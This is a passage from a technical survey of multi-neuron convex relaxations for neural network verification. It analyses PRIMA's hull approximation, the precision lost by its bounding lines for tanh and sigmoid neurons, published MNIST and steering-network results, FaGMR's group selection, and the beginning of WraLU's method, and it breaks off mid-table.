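The counting argument for three dimensions also has a gap. PDDM shoots rays only from points that satisfy all the inequalities of the other polytope, and an edge may have no such endpoint. For example, let $P^*$ and $Q^*$ be the rectangles $[-3,3]\times[-1,1]$ and $[-1,1]\times[-3,3]$. They intersect in a square, and each corner of the square lies on an edge of each rectangle. But all the corners of each rectangle are outside the other, so PDDM has no point to start from. The method as described would return no inequalities, which is sound but useless.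 This example cannot arise in SBLM, because siblings meet only along a cut, while the polytopes $P$ and $Q$ corresponding to these rectangles overlap. However, the published proof does not rule out other cases, so the guarantee in three dimensions needs the extra condition that each edge containing a vertex of the intersection has an endpoint inside the other polytope.

### Running time

Let $n_v$ be the largest number of corners of the two polytopes $P$ and $Q$, and $n_a$ the largest number of inequalities. Müller and colleagues prove a worst-case running time of

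$$O\!\left(n_v \cdot n_a^4 + n_a^2\log n_a^2\right).$$

In the dual, $n_a$ counts points and $n_v$ counts inequalities. If half the points are inside, each direction shoots $n_a^2/4$ rays, so the merged list has at most $2(n_a + n_a^2/4)$ points. Removing redundant points takes longer than shooting the rays. PDDM first sorts the list by how many inequalities each point meets with equality, which gives the second term. It then compares up to $n_a^4/8$ pairs of points, and each comparison can involve every inequality, which gives the first term. Müller and colleagues called the growth in $n_a$ quartic in their 2021 preprint, which matches the formula, but quadratic at one point in the published paper.

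The power of 4 does not depend on the dimension, but the exponent in Chazelle's bound for exact hulls rises with it. In six dimensions, doubling the number of corners multiplies the main term of Chazelle's bound by eight. If the number of inequalities stays the same, it only doubles PDDM's bound. This matters for tanh and sigmoid because their pieces gain corners with every output that SBLM adds.

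The bound covers only one merge, but SBLM uses the result of each merge as the input to the next. A group of three neurons has three levels of merging, so without the removal step, 30 inequalities could grow to 510 after the first level, about 131,000 after the second, and 8.6 billion after the third.

### Measurements on ReLU groups

Müller and colleagues compared SBLM with PDDM to the exact hull on the MNIST network with 5 layers of 100 ReLUs. They recorded all the groups of three neurons, about 360, that PRIMA processed for one image.

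| Average per group | Exact hull | SBLM with PDDM | Three separate triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inequalities | 156 | 44 | – |
| Volume, relative to the exact hull | 1 | about 1.05 | about 4 |
| Speed, relative to the exact hull | 1 | about 200 | – |

By these averages, PDDM keeps about 98% of the volume reduction that the exact joint hull achieves over separate triangles. The volumes are in six dimensions, so a volume 5% larger corresponds to less than 1% per direction, and a volume 4 times as large to about 26%. Most of the exact hull's 156 inequalities cut off very little, since a region with fewer than a third as many is nearly as tight.

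The shorter lists also help after the hulls are finished. For 360 groups, the LP receives about 16,000 joint inequalities instead of 56,000. Over 100 images, the final LP took an eighth of the time it took with exact hulls. Both effects contribute to the drop from 107.0 to 15.5 seconds per image when PDDM replaces exact hulls within SBLM. A second series of runs adds refinement, in which PRIMA solves further LPs to tighten the pre-activation bounds of individual neurons:

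| Method | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hull, all outputs at once | 28 verified, 133.3 s | 52 verified, 313.0 s |
| SBLM with PDDM | 28 verified, 15.5 s | 55 verified, 99.8 s |

With refinement, the approximate hulls verified three more images than the exact ones. Refinement solves many LPs under a time limit, and Müller and colleagues attribute the gain to the approximate hulls having fewer inequalities, which lets more of these LPs finish and produce tighter bounds. With unlimited solver time, the looser hulls could not verify more images than the exact ones. Refinement with PDDM also took less time than exact hulls without refinement and verified almost twice as many images.

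The direct method spends most of its running time computing hulls. With SBLM and PDDM, computing hulls takes about half the running time on this network and only 7% on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, where solving the LP takes the most time. An even faster hull routine would therefore save little time on larger networks.

All these measurements come from ReLU networks, where the bounds on each piece are exact, so the 5% excess volume is due to PDDM alone. They do not measure the loss for tanh or sigmoid, whose lifted pieces have more corners and are already too large before PDDM merges them.

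## What is lost when the bounds on each interval are inexact

Even a perfect hull routine would not give PRIMA the tightest region for a group of tanh or sigmoid neurons. As Müller and colleagues note, the lines that bound the activation on each interval are inexact, so the polytopes are already too large before the hull routine receives them. Their convex hull contains every point of each polytope, including the extra ones. A sound routine cannot drop the extra points, because a list of corners does not show which points lie on the curve and which only the lines allow. The loss depends on the lines and the pieces, so a verifier has to reduce it before computing any hull.

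### A sigmoid on [−2, 2], split at 0

On the left piece, PRIMA's upper line is the chord from (−2, 0.119) to (0, 0.5). The lower line is the tangent at −2, which has slope 0.105. The lines meet at −2 and are 0.171 apart at 0, so they enclose a triangle of area 0.171. Rotating this triangle by half a turn around (0, 0.5) gives the region on the right piece.

The hull of the two triangles is a parallelogram with corners (−2, 0.119), (0, 0.329), (2, 0.881) and (0, 0.671). Its area is

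$$\tfrac12 \cdot 4 \cdot (0.671-0.329) \approx 0.683,$$

which is 3.8 times the 0.179 of the exact hull. Most of the excess is near the middle. The sigmoid is exactly 0.5 at 0, but the hull allows any output from 0.329 to 0.671, because each tangent touches the curve only at the outer end of its piece.

DeepPoly's unsplit region has an area of 1.366, and PRIMA's splitting halves it. But the best unsplit pair of lines, which run from the endpoints and touch the curve, encloses only 0.218. PRIMA's region is three times as large as this, although it uses twice as many lines. PRIMA's rule for choosing the split point does not prevent this because it minimises the total area of the two triangles, 0.342, and not the area of their hull, which also includes the space between them and is twice as large.

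These figures assume the lines that Müller and colleagues published. If ERAN's code uses different ones, its loss will differ too.

### Better lines on the same two pieces

The split itself is not the problem. With the same pieces and the same chords, other tangents give much smaller hulls:

| Lines on each half of $[-2, 2]$ | Corners of each piece | Area of the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Chord, tangent at the outer end (PRIMA) | 3 | 0.683 |
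| Chord, tangents at both ends | 3 | 0.281 |
| Chord, tangent at the midpoint | 4 | 0.232 |
| Chord, tangent at ±0.917 | 4 | 0.218 |
| The curve itself and the chord | – | 0.179 |

The tangents at ±0.917 are the best lines for the unsplit interval, so they give the same area as without a split. Midpoint tangents come close and need no search. boundlab, a verification library for PyTorch, uses them for tanh when the interval lies on one side of 0. When the interval contains 0, it uses the smaller of the slopes at its two ends, as DeepPoly does, and its documentation describes the result as sound but not the tightest.

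Tangents inside a piece are a disadvantage for groups of neurons because they leave a gap at both ends of the piece. Each region then becomes a quadrilateral instead of a triangle, so a box-shaped part of a three-neuron group has 64 corners instead of 27.

Using tangents at both ends avoids this. The region is still a triangle, because the new tangent replaces the vertical side at 0. Two corners lie on the curve, and the third is where the tangents cross, at $z \approx -1.178$ on the left piece. The tangent at 0 is $y = \frac12 + \frac14 z$. SBLM already accepts several lines on each side, so PRIMA could add this tangent without changing its hull routine.

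Single-neuron verifiers can save time by avoiding tangent searches, but they lose some precision, as the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes for DeepZ, a predecessor of DeepPoly. The time saved matters less for PRIMA, because each group takes about 10 milliseconds anyway. One version of RStar, a verifier by Choi, Ivashchenko and colleagues, already uses more lines, with four linear constraints per sigmoid or tanh neuron.

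Tuning the slopes, as Chevalier and colleagues do for single neurons, would take much longer within SBLM, because every change to a neuron's slope would require new hulls for all groups that contain it.

### Area and provable bounds

A region's area only roughly indicates how tight its bounds are. The table below shows the lower bounds that four regions give on $y - cz$ at the three values of $c$ used earlier for a single sigmoid.

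| Quantity to minimise | True minimum | Best unsplit pair | PRIMA's lines, split at 0 | The same, plus the tangent at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 0.119 | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| $y - 0.15z$ | 0.407 | 0.365 | 0.329 | 0.382 |
| $y - 0.25z$ | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.329 | 0.381 |

With the tangent at 0, the split region does at least as well as the unsplit pair in all three rows, although its area is 29% larger. The unsplit pair does better only when $c$ is between about 0.17 and 0.21. The large area of PRIMA's own lines does weaken their bounds, which are worse than the unsplit pair's in two of the three rows.

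*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that tighter bounding lines for each neuron can reduce the size of the perturbations certified for the whole network.

### How the lines can cancel a joint constraint

Loose bounding lines can remove the benefit of treating a group of neurons jointly. In the earlier diamond example, two tanh neurons have pre-activations satisfying $|x_1| + |x_2| \le 2$, and PRIMA splits both ranges at 0. The table gives the largest $y_1 + y_2$ that each region allows at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, where the true sum is 0. Every entry assumes an exact hull routine.

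| Lines on each half of $[-2, 2]$ | Separate regions | Joint region |
|---|---|---|
| PRIMA's lines | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| PRIMA's lines and the tangent at 0 | 0.636 | 0.511 |
| Unlimited tangents | 0.398 | about 0.35 |
| No lines, exact curves | 0.398 | 0.315 |

PRIMA's lines allow each output to reach 0.823 at pre-activation 0. In one of the four parts, both neurons use their upper tangents. The point (0, 0) is a corner of that part, so the joint region allows both outputs to reach 0.823 at once. The hull is exact, but it still lacks the joint constraint that would rule this out.

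Adding the tangent at 0 fixes both outputs at 0 at that corner, and the joint region becomes tighter than the separate ones. The sum can still reach 0.511, partly because the two tangents on each piece cross at a point off the curve. More tangents would reduce this error.

But tangents alone cannot bring the joint figure down to 0.315. To the left of 0, tanh is convex, and the chord is the lowest straight line that stays above it on the whole piece, so only shorter pieces can tighten this upper bound. On $[-2, 0]$, the chord allows an output of −0.482 at pre-activation −1, where tanh is −0.762. This does not matter for one neuron alone, because the upper boundary of its hull passes above the chord. In a group, the second neuron can have a high output at the same input, and the chord then helps determine the joint bound.

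### Smaller pieces, and what they cost

Let a piece run from $a$ to $b$, with width $w = b - a$. For a twice differentiable function $f$, the difference between the function and its chord at a point $x$ is

$$f(x) - \text{chord}(x) = \tfrac12 f''(\xi)\,(x-a)(x-b)$$

for some $\xi$ in the piece. The product $(x-a)(b-x)$ is largest at the midpoint, where it equals $w^2/4$. The chord's error is therefore at most

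$$\frac{w^2}{8}\,\max|f''|.$$

The tangent at $a$ has an error of $\frac12 f''(\xi)(x-a)^2$, which can reach $\frac{w^2}{2}\max|f''|$ at the far end. This is four times the bound for the chord, so PRIMA's single tangent is the weaker of its two lines. With tangents at both ends, every point is within $w/2$ of a tangent point, and the bound falls to $\frac{w^2}{8}\max|f''|$. A second tangent therefore lowers the worst-case error bound on that side of the region as much as cutting the piece in half would.

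For sigmoid, $\max|f''|$ is $\sqrt3/18 \approx 0.096$, and for tanh it is eight times as large. On the sigmoid piece $[-2, 0]$, the formulas bound the chord's error by 0.048 and the tangent's by 0.192. The actual maximum errors are 0.041 and 0.171, so the bounds are fairly close.

Halving the pieces divides these error bounds by four, but the number of parts grows quickly. With $m$ pieces per neuron and $k$ neurons, SBLM can have up to $m^k$ parts. The next table applies PRIMA's rule for the lines to equal pieces of the sigmoid on $[-2, 2]$:

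| Pieces per neuron | Parts for three neurons | Hull area with PRIMA's lines | Hull area with tangents at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.683 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.342 | 0.193 |
| 8 | 512 | 0.227 | 0.185 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 0.191 | – |

With PRIMA's lines, even eight pieces enclose more area than the best unsplit pair, at 0.218. Four pieces with two tangents each give almost the same area as 16 pieces with one tangent each. For a single neuron's hull, extra tangents can replace pieces altogether. Adding the tangents at −1 and 1 to the two-piece version also gives 0.193, with 8 parts instead of 64.

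Merging $m^k$ parts two at a time takes $m^k - 1$ hulls. For three neurons, that is 7 hulls when each neuron has two pieces, 63 with four, and 511 with eight. If every hull took equally long, PRIMA's 10 milliseconds per group would become 90 milliseconds with four pieces and 0.7 seconds with eight. In general, reducing the worst error by a factor of 100 takes ten times as many pieces per neuron, and so 1,000 times as many parts for a group of three.

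This growth comes from treating the neurons jointly. For activations without a convenient formula, Kern and colleagues build upper and lower envelopes from many short line segments, then use them to place one line above and one below each neuron's curve. All neurons in a layer share these envelopes, so refining an envelope adds segments without multiplying the number of cases across neurons.

It therefore makes sense for a group verifier to add tangent lines before pieces. Extra tangents reduce much of the loss without adding parts, but reducing the remaining error in the chords requires more pieces. Extra tangents can still add corners to parts that are not boxes and inequalities to the final polytope.

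### When the interval itself is too wide

The lines also depend on the pre-activation bounds $l$ and $u$, which are usually inexact after the first layer. Suppose a sigmoid's pre-activation ranges over $[-2, 2]$, but the verifier has only proved $[-3, 3]$. Its lines must then be valid on the wider interval. PRIMA still splits at 0, but its outer tangents now touch the curve at −3 and 3, where the slope is 0.045, instead of at −2 and 2, where it is 0.105.

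The table compares the regions only between −2 and 2, the inputs that can really occur.

| Area between −2 and 2 | Lines drawn for $[-2, 2]$ | Lines drawn for $[-3, 3]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hull | 0.179 | 0.489 |
| PRIMA's lines | 0.683 | 1.691 |
| PRIMA's lines and the tangent at 0 | 0.281 | 0.781 |

Making the interval 50% wider multiplies the area by about 2.5 for PRIMA's lines and by 2.7 to 2.8 in the other two rows. The exact hull on the wider interval is looser than three straight lines per piece on the correct interval, so a better description of the curve cannot make up for bounds this loose.

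The error also carries over to the next layer. Verifiers that use backsubstitution compute a layer's bounds from the lines in all earlier layers, as Kern and colleagues describe. For example, if two sigmoid neurons with outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ have the same pre-activation $z$, and a neuron in the next layer computes $4y_1 - 4y_2$, the true value is always 0. Backsubstitution gets the upper limit by replacing $y_1$ with its upper line and $y_2$ with its lower line, and does the opposite for the lower limit. DeepPoly's lines are parallel here, so the computed limits are plus and minus four times the vertical distance between them.

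| | First layer bounded by $[-2, 2]$ | First layer bounded by $[-3, 3]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between DeepPoly's lines | 0.342 | 0.634 |
| Bounds on the next pre-activation | ±1.37 | ±2.54 |
| Range of outputs PRIMA's lines allow there at 0 | 0.151 | 0.509 |

If an interval in the first layer is 1.5 times too wide, the next interval becomes 1.9 times as wide, and the gap between the lines there becomes 3.4 times as large. Two identical neurons are an extreme case because their errors should cancel completely, but the same mechanism applies whenever a neuron combines outputs that depend on one another.

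PRIMA can reduce this error by refining the pre-activation bounds with LPs. In Müller and colleagues' parameter study on the 5-layer ReLU network, refinement raised the number of verified images from 21 to 27 with separate triangles, and from 28 to 45 with joint constraints. Joint constraints tighten the LPs used to compute the new bounds, and tighter bounds in turn produce tighter joint constraints. In a separate runtime comparison, they report 55 verified images instead of 45 in about the same time, and do not explain the difference.

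For ReLU, PRIMA can also refine the second layer with a mixed-integer program, which uses yes-or-no variables to record which side of zero each ReLU's input is on. The program represents the first layer's activations exactly, and using it raised the count from 45 to 54. No finite number of linear pieces represents a sigmoid or tanh exactly, so the same refinement would still include the error from approximating the curve with lines.

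### Which losses anyone has measured

In addition to the losses from the lines and the pre-activation bounds, PRIMA loses precision because it encloses the inputs of each group in an octahedral region, approximates hulls in more than three dimensions, and leaves many neurons without a common group. Müller and colleagues measured several of these effects for ReLU, but none separately for tanh or sigmoid.

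| Source of the loss | Evidence for ReLU | Evidence for tanh and sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Lines on each piece | No loss, since the lines are exact | No measurement on trained networks |
| Loose pre-activation bounds | Refinement raises the count from 28 to 45 images | Tested only together with joint constraints |
| Octahedral input regions | No separate measurement | No separate measurement |
| Approximate hulls | About 5% more volume for groups of three | No separate measurement |
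| Neurons without a common group | 26 images with sets of 10 neurons, 28 with sets of 20 or 100 | Sets of 10 only, with no comparison |

The single-neuron example suggests that the lines can lose much more precision than the hull routine. If the pre-activations of three sigmoid neurons fill the box $[-2, 2]^3$, the hull of the group is the product of the three separate hulls. PRIMA's lines then enclose $3.8^3 \approx 56$ times the volume of the curved hull, even with an exact hull routine. Adding the tangent at 0 reduces the factor to about 3.9. The 5% for the approximate hulls is small by comparison, but it comes from ReLU groups and could be larger for tanh and sigmoid, whose parts have more corners.

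The factor of 56 is for a box, which is a simple case, and it does not measure how many proofs fail. Real groups have other intervals and dependent inputs, and the region has to be tight only near the LP's worst-case point. Comparisons between complete methods do not isolate the effect of the lines either. Ma, Wang and Bai claim an average 150-fold gain in precision for *WraAct*, a later method, on its project page, but WraAct changes more than the hull routine.

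The losses also affect one another, so fixing one may have little effect while another remains. For the two tanh neurons on the diamond, a common group gives no improvement with PRIMA's lines, but it lowers the largest sum from 0.636 to 0.511 once the tangent at 0 is added. Larger sets or more groups could therefore show no benefit in a test with the present lines but a clear benefit with better ones.

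## The MNIST experiments on tanh and sigmoid networks

PRIMA's regions for tanh and sigmoid neurons are loose, but PRIMA certifies far more images with them than DeepPoly does with its lines. Müller and colleagues published tests in 2022 on eight small networks for handwritten digits. Of the 788 images that the networks classified correctly, DeepPoly certified 252 and PRIMA certified 444. PRIMA took roughly 70 to 670 times as long as DeepPoly. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from treating neurons jointly, because PRIMA differs from DeepPoly in several ways.

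### Eight networks, 100 images each

Six of the eight networks are fully connected, with names like 6×100 for six layers of 100 neurons. The other two, both called ConvSmall, are convolutional and have 3,604 neurons in three layers. All eight come from standard training, with no step to make them robust or easy to certify. For each network, Müller and colleagues used 100 MNIST images and chose the radius ε so that DeepPoly would certify fewer than half of them. PRIMA sorted the neurons into sets of 10, and the 2021 preprint by Müller and colleagues specifies groups of three.

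| Network | ε | Correctly classified | DeepPoly: verified | DeepPoly: seconds per image | PRIMA: verified | PRIMA: seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh 6×100 | 0.006 | 97 | 38 | 0.3 | 61 | 72.5 |
| Tanh 9×100 | 0.006 | 98 | 18 | 0.4 | 52 | 186.0 |
| Tanh 6×200 | 0.002 | 98 | 39 | 0.6 | 68 | 170.0 |
| Tanh ConvSmall | 0.005 | 99 | 16 | 0.4 | 30 | 27.8 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 0.015 | 99 | 30 | 0.3 | 53 | 96.9 |
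| Sigmoid 9×100 | 0.015 | 99 | 38 | 0.5 | 56 | 336.4 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 0.012 | 99 | 43 | 1.0 | 73 | 267.0 |
| Sigmoid ConvSmall | 0.014 | 99 | 30 | 0.5 | 51 | 47.0 |

The gain ranges from 14 to 34 images. The figures in the paper's abstract, up to 34% more images for tanh and 30% for sigmoid, are percentage points. The largest gain is much bigger in relative terms, since PRIMA certified almost three times as many images as DeepPoly on the tanh 9×100 network.

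The average times understate how long hard images take. PRIMA tries DeepPoly first, so any image that DeepPoly can certify takes about a second or less. On the sigmoid 9×100 network, the other 61 images took about nine minutes each. PRIMA's total running time per additional certificate was about 3 minutes on the tanh ConvSmall network and 31 minutes on the sigmoid 9×100 network.

### What the test leaves open

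Because PRIMA starts with DeepPoly, it could not have certified fewer images than DeepPoly alone. The test therefore measures only the size of the gain, at one radius per network. The gain must shrink at small enough radii, where both methods would certify nearly every image, and at large enough radii, where neither would certify any. The sample is small, but chance in the choice of images does not explain the result, since even the smallest gain, 14 images in 100, has a standard error of only about 3.5 images.

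The rows are hard to compare because the networks and most of the radii differ. With tanh at radius 0.006, DeepPoly's count falls from 38 with six layers to 18 with nine, while PRIMA's falls only from 61 to 52. This is consistent with DeepPoly's errors building up faster with depth than PRIMA's, but with sigmoid at radius 0.015, both counts rise with depth.

The radii are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 grey levels, as is usual for MNIST, a radius of 0.002 is half a grey level, so the only digital image in that ball is the original. The largest radius, 0.015, is just under four grey levels.

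For ReLU networks, Müller and colleagues also report how many images an attack found no adversarial example for, which is an upper bound on how many any verifier could certify. They give no such number for tanh and sigmoid networks. PRIMA failed to certify 344 correctly classified images, and it is unknown how many of them have adversarial examples.

The gain over DeepPoly may be larger than it would be over the best single-neuron method. On $[-2, 2]$, CROWN's two lines around the sigmoid enclose less than a sixth of the area that DeepPoly's do, although Müller and colleagues say that DeepPoly is about as precise as CROWN and another verifier, CNN-Cert, on these activations. A comparison with CROWN on the same eight networks would have been more informative.

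### Which part of PRIMA produced the gain

On the fully connected networks, PRIMA also refined the pre-activation bounds by solving LPs for individual neurons. Müller and colleagues did not test the refinement or the joint constraints alone on tanh or sigmoid networks, so their results do not separate the two effects.

The closest evidence is their parameter study on the ReLU network with 5 layers of 100 neurons, at radius 0.026. That network classifies 99 of the 100 images correctly, but 9 of those have known counterexamples, so no verifier could certify more than 90.

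| Joint constraints | Refinement of pre-activation bounds | Exact encoding of the last layers | Verified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | None | 21 | 2.6 |
| Yes | None | None | 28 | 16.6 |
| No | LP | None | 27 | 24.2 |
| Yes | LP | None | 45 | 99.4 |
| No | None | 30 neurons in 1 layer | 23 | 4.6 |
| Yes | None | 30 neurons in 1 layer | 30 | 42.0 |
| Yes | None | 100 neurons in 2 layers | 35 | 117.4 |
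| Yes | LP, exact for layer 2 | None | 54 | 115.2 |
| Yes | LP, exact for layer 2 | 100 neurons in 2 layers | 60 | 189.2 |

Joint constraints alone add 7 images and LP refinement alone adds 6, but together they add 24. If tanh networks behave similarly, neither change alone would explain most of the gain on the fully connected networks. In a related result, Chevalier and colleagues concluded that even the tightest possible lines for single sigmoid neurons give their full benefit only with good pre-activation bounds.

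Refinement could matter somewhat more for sigmoid than for ReLU. In the earlier example, when the verifier proves $[-3, 3]$ instead of $[-2, 2]$, PRIMA's region for the sigmoid grows by a factor of 2.5, while the area of the ReLU triangle only doubles, from 2 to 4. But the exact encodings in the last rows of the table have no equivalent for tanh or sigmoid.

Müller and colleagues did not refine the bounds on the convolutional networks, yet PRIMA still raised the number of certified images from 16 to 30 with tanh and from 30 to 51 with sigmoid, so refinement cannot fully explain the gains. But these gains need not come from joint constraints either. Splitting each neuron's range tightens the region around a single neuron, and on $[-2, 2]$ it halves the area of DeepPoly's region for the sigmoid. A group's polytope includes this improvement even when it adds no constraint on how the neurons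 depend on one another, as happened with the two tanh neurons on the diamond.

The ReLU study avoids this problem because its baseline is the triangle, which is the best region for one neuron. For tanh and sigmoid, the equivalent baseline would be PRIMA with groups of one, which would use the same split and the same lines but no joint constraints. Running it with and without refinement on the same eight networks would separate all three effects.

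### Where the time goes

The hull computations probably account for only a small part of these running times. With sets of 10 neurons and groups that share at most one neuron, a layer of 100 neurons has at most 130 groups, so the 6×100 network has at most 780. At 10 milliseconds per group, the hull computations take about 8 seconds, while PRIMA took about two minutes on each image that DeepPoly could not certify. Müller and colleagues do not state the overlap for tanh and sigmoid, so this estimate assumes an overlap of one neuron, the setting in most of the parameter study.

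Solving LPs probably takes most of the remaining time. Refinement can require two LPs for each tanh neuron after the first layer, which is up to 1,000 per image for the 6×100 network and up to 2,000 for the 6×200 network. The final margins require at most nine. The two convolutional networks, which ran without refinement, took the least time for each activation even though they have three to six times as many neurons as the fully connected ones. They also ran on a different machine, so the comparison is only rough.

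Computing hulls faster does not reduce the time spent solving LPs. Each group is a small problem of fixed size, and a verifier can process many groups independently. An LP has to combine the constraints of all earlier layers, so it grows with the network, and its solution time usually grows faster than its size. Every extra group also makes the LP larger. Müller and colleagues call their LP solver, which runs on a CPU, the main bottleneck for large networks.

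The comparison of PRIMA with β-CROWN, a GPU-based verifier for ReLU networks, is consistent with this. On a CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 neurons, PRIMA certified 57 of 100 images in 53 seconds each, while β-CROWN certified 43 in 209 seconds each. On a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 neurons, PRIMA certified 43 in 260 seconds each, and β-CROWN certified 46 in 234 seconds each.

However, generating constraints can take longer than solving the LPs. Tang, Zheng and Liu, in *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* (2023), measured PRIMA's running time on several ReLU networks. On an MNIST network with 5 layers of 100 neurons, solving LPs took 87% of the time. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at radius 4/255, solving LPs took about a third of the time, and generating constraints took the rest. They don't report a separate time for computing the octahedral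 input regions, which may account for part of the constraint-generation time.

### Choosing which neurons to group

If LPs dominate the running time, the most useful groups are those that tighten the result without adding many constraints. The evidence on how to find such groups comes mainly from ReLU networks. In the earlier ReLU-only test of random groups, Müller and colleagues found that PRIMA's own groups had an advantage of about 10 percentage points, which shrank to 3.4 with a tenth as many groups because a few random groups rarely overlap. The results were consistent across random seeds.

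Tang and colleagues also tested tanh and sigmoid. Their verifier, FaGMR, replaces PRIMA's rule for choosing groups and keeps the rest. It prefers groups whose joint region has a small volume, since a small region should give tight constraints. Computing the exact volume would require the hull first, so FaGMR uses two quick estimates. Let $P$ be the octahedral input region of a group of $k$ neurons, and let $K$ be the polytope that SBLM would return. With $w_i$ for the width of neuron $i$'s input range and $v_i$ for the width of its output range, the estimates are

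$$\frac{1}{(2k)!}\prod_{i=1}^{k} w_i v_i \;\le\; \operatorname{Vol}(K) \;\le\; \operatorname{Vol}(P)\prod_{i=1}^{k} v_i.$$

In one example, two ReLUs have inputs in $[-1, 1]$ and $[-\frac12, \frac12]$, and $P$ has area 1. The lower and upper estimates are 1/24 and 1/2. For each neuron, FaGMR goes through all groups that contain it. It drops a group whose lower estimate is at least as large as the upper estimate of a group it has already selected. If a new group's upper estimate is no larger than the lower estimate of a selected group, FaGMR replaces the whole selection with the new group. If neither condition holds, it adds the new group to the selection.

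The upper estimate is correct, but the lower one can be too high. A thin diagonal strip across a square reaches all four sides and has almost no area, yet the two-dimensional formula would give it at least half the area of the square. Such strips arise when two pre-activations are nearly equal, which is when joint constraints can help most. A wrong estimate cannot make a certificate false, because the estimates only decide which groups to use. Selecting by volume also favours neurons with narrow ranges, whether or not they depend on each other. In Tang and colleagues' example with five neurons, the one with the narrowest range appears in four of the six selected groups and the one with the widest range in only one.

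Their tanh and sigmoid results, on MNIST networks, are as follows:

| Network | ε | Images | Average groups: PRIMA | Average groups: FaGMR | Seconds: PRIMA | Seconds: FaGMR | Verified: PRIMA | Verified: FaGMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×500 | 0.012 | 95 | 6,200 | 3,800 | 640.9 | 570.0 | 95 | 95 |
| Sigmoid ConvMed | 0.014 | 99 | 6,300 | 5,900 | 255.6 | 252.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Tanh 6×500 | 0.005 | 99 | 407 | 185 | 211.8 | 194.9 | 97 | 98 |
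| Tanh ConvMed | 0.005 | 98 | 1,200 | 446 | 220.4 | 191.8 | 98 | 98 |

FaGMR used up to 63% fewer groups but was only 8.3% faster on average. The one additional image on the tanh 6×500 network is due to PRIMA running out of memory. Since both verifiers certified nearly every image, the test could hardly have shown a loss of precision from using fewer groups. A harder setting, such as the radii at which PRIMA certifies about half the images, would be a better test.

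These near-perfect counts also depend heavily on the network. The two ConvMed networks have as many neurons and layers as the ConvSmall networks in PRIMA's test, and were tested at the same radii. PRIMA certified all the images on the ConvMed networks but only 30 and 51 on the ConvSmall ones. A likely reason is adversarial training (training on attacked images), which Tang and colleagues list for both ConvMed networks. But PRIMA also certified almost all the images on the 6×500 networks, which they list as trained without it.

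*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* builds joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. Its one test with sigmoid used a network that also contains leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope below 0. The test had 36 robustness queries, all about a single MNIST image at four radii. The verifier Marabou settled 27 of them with joint constraints for selected neurons, 18 with DeepPoly alone, and 18 with joint constraints for nearly all neurons. Like PRIMA, the selective method also uses LPs to tighten bounds, so its gain over DeepPoly may not come only from the joint constraints.

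### A steering network with ReLU and tanh

One of the largest networks in PRIMA's tests predicts a steering angle from a camera image. It has 107,032 neurons, more than 27 million connections and both ReLU and tanh activations. Müller and colleagues trained it adversarially on a public driving dataset and tested it on every 20th of 1,974 test images, or about 100. The output is a number rather than a class, so the verifier has to bound the angles that the network can predict when every pixel value may change by up to ε. The baseline is GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards.

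| | GPUPoly, ε = 1/255 | PRIMA, ε = 1/255 | GPUPoly, ε = 2/255 | PRIMA, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error without perturbation | 7.37° | 7.37° | 7.37° | 7.37° |
| Average error under attack | 9.41° | 9.41° | 11.46° | 11.46° |
| Certified limit on the average error | 10.35° | 10.17° | 18.35° | 17.05° |
| Average width of the certified range | 5.75° | 5.30° | 19.63° | 17.03° |
| Seconds per image | 1.55 | 154.2 | 2.41 | 239.5 |

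The true worst-case error lies between the error under attack and the certified limit. PRIMA narrows this gap by about 19% compared with GPUPoly at both radii. At 1/255, the reduction is less than 0.2° because GPUPoly's limit is already close to the error under attack. At 2/255, it is 1.3°, and the certified range becomes 13% narrower. PRIMA takes about 100 times as long as GPUPoly at each radius.

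Doubling the radius more than triples the width of PRIMA's certified range but raises the error under attack by only about 2°. Some of that extra width may be real, since the attack might miss the worst inputs, but much of it probably comes from relaxations that loosen as the intervals grow. The experiment shows that joint constraints are feasible on a network of this size, taking minutes per image. Müller and colleagues do not separate the effect of the tanh neurons from that of the ReLUs, so the experiment does not test the tanh constraints in particular.

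## WraAct: building the joint region without the splitting tree

WraAct, a later method than PRIMA, gives some evidence of how many more images a tighter joint region would certify, which PRIMA's tests do not show. Ma, Wang and Bai describe it in *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (2025). WraAct bounds the activation by functions made of two linear pieces, then builds a polytope around those functions. It has no tree of parts to split and merge. The polytope construction comes from WraLU, an earlier method for ReLU.

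### WraLU: tilting the sides of the input region

Ma, Li and Bai (2024), in *ReLU Hull Approximation*, start from the fact that ReLU is convex. Its two linear pieces form the lower boundary of the hull, given by $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$, so the paper's method, WraLU, only has to find upper bounds on the outputs. It finds them by tilting the sides of the input region.

Let $a(x) \ge 0$ be one of the region's inequalities. WraLU finds the largest $\beta$ such that $a(x) \ge \beta y_1$ at every corner of the region, where $y_1$ is the neuron's true output. This $\beta$ is the smallest ratio $a(x)/y_1$ over the corners where $y_1$ is positive. WraLU then does the same with $y_1 - x_1$ in place of $y_1$. If only one of the two values of $\beta$ is positive, it keeps the corresponding inequality, and if both are zero, it keeps the original. Both can be positive when the original inequality is redundant,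 and WraLU then subtracts both terms from $a(x)$.

Testing only the corners is sound because $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $y_1 - x_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$ are both convex. Subtracting a convex function from a linear one gives a concave function, and a concave function on a polytope has its minimum at a corner.

Ma and colleagues use the same example as PRIMA, the diamond with its top cut off at $x_2 = 1.2$. The first output gives:

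| Input inequality | $\beta$ for $y_1$ | $\beta$ for $y_1 - x_1$ | Inequality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
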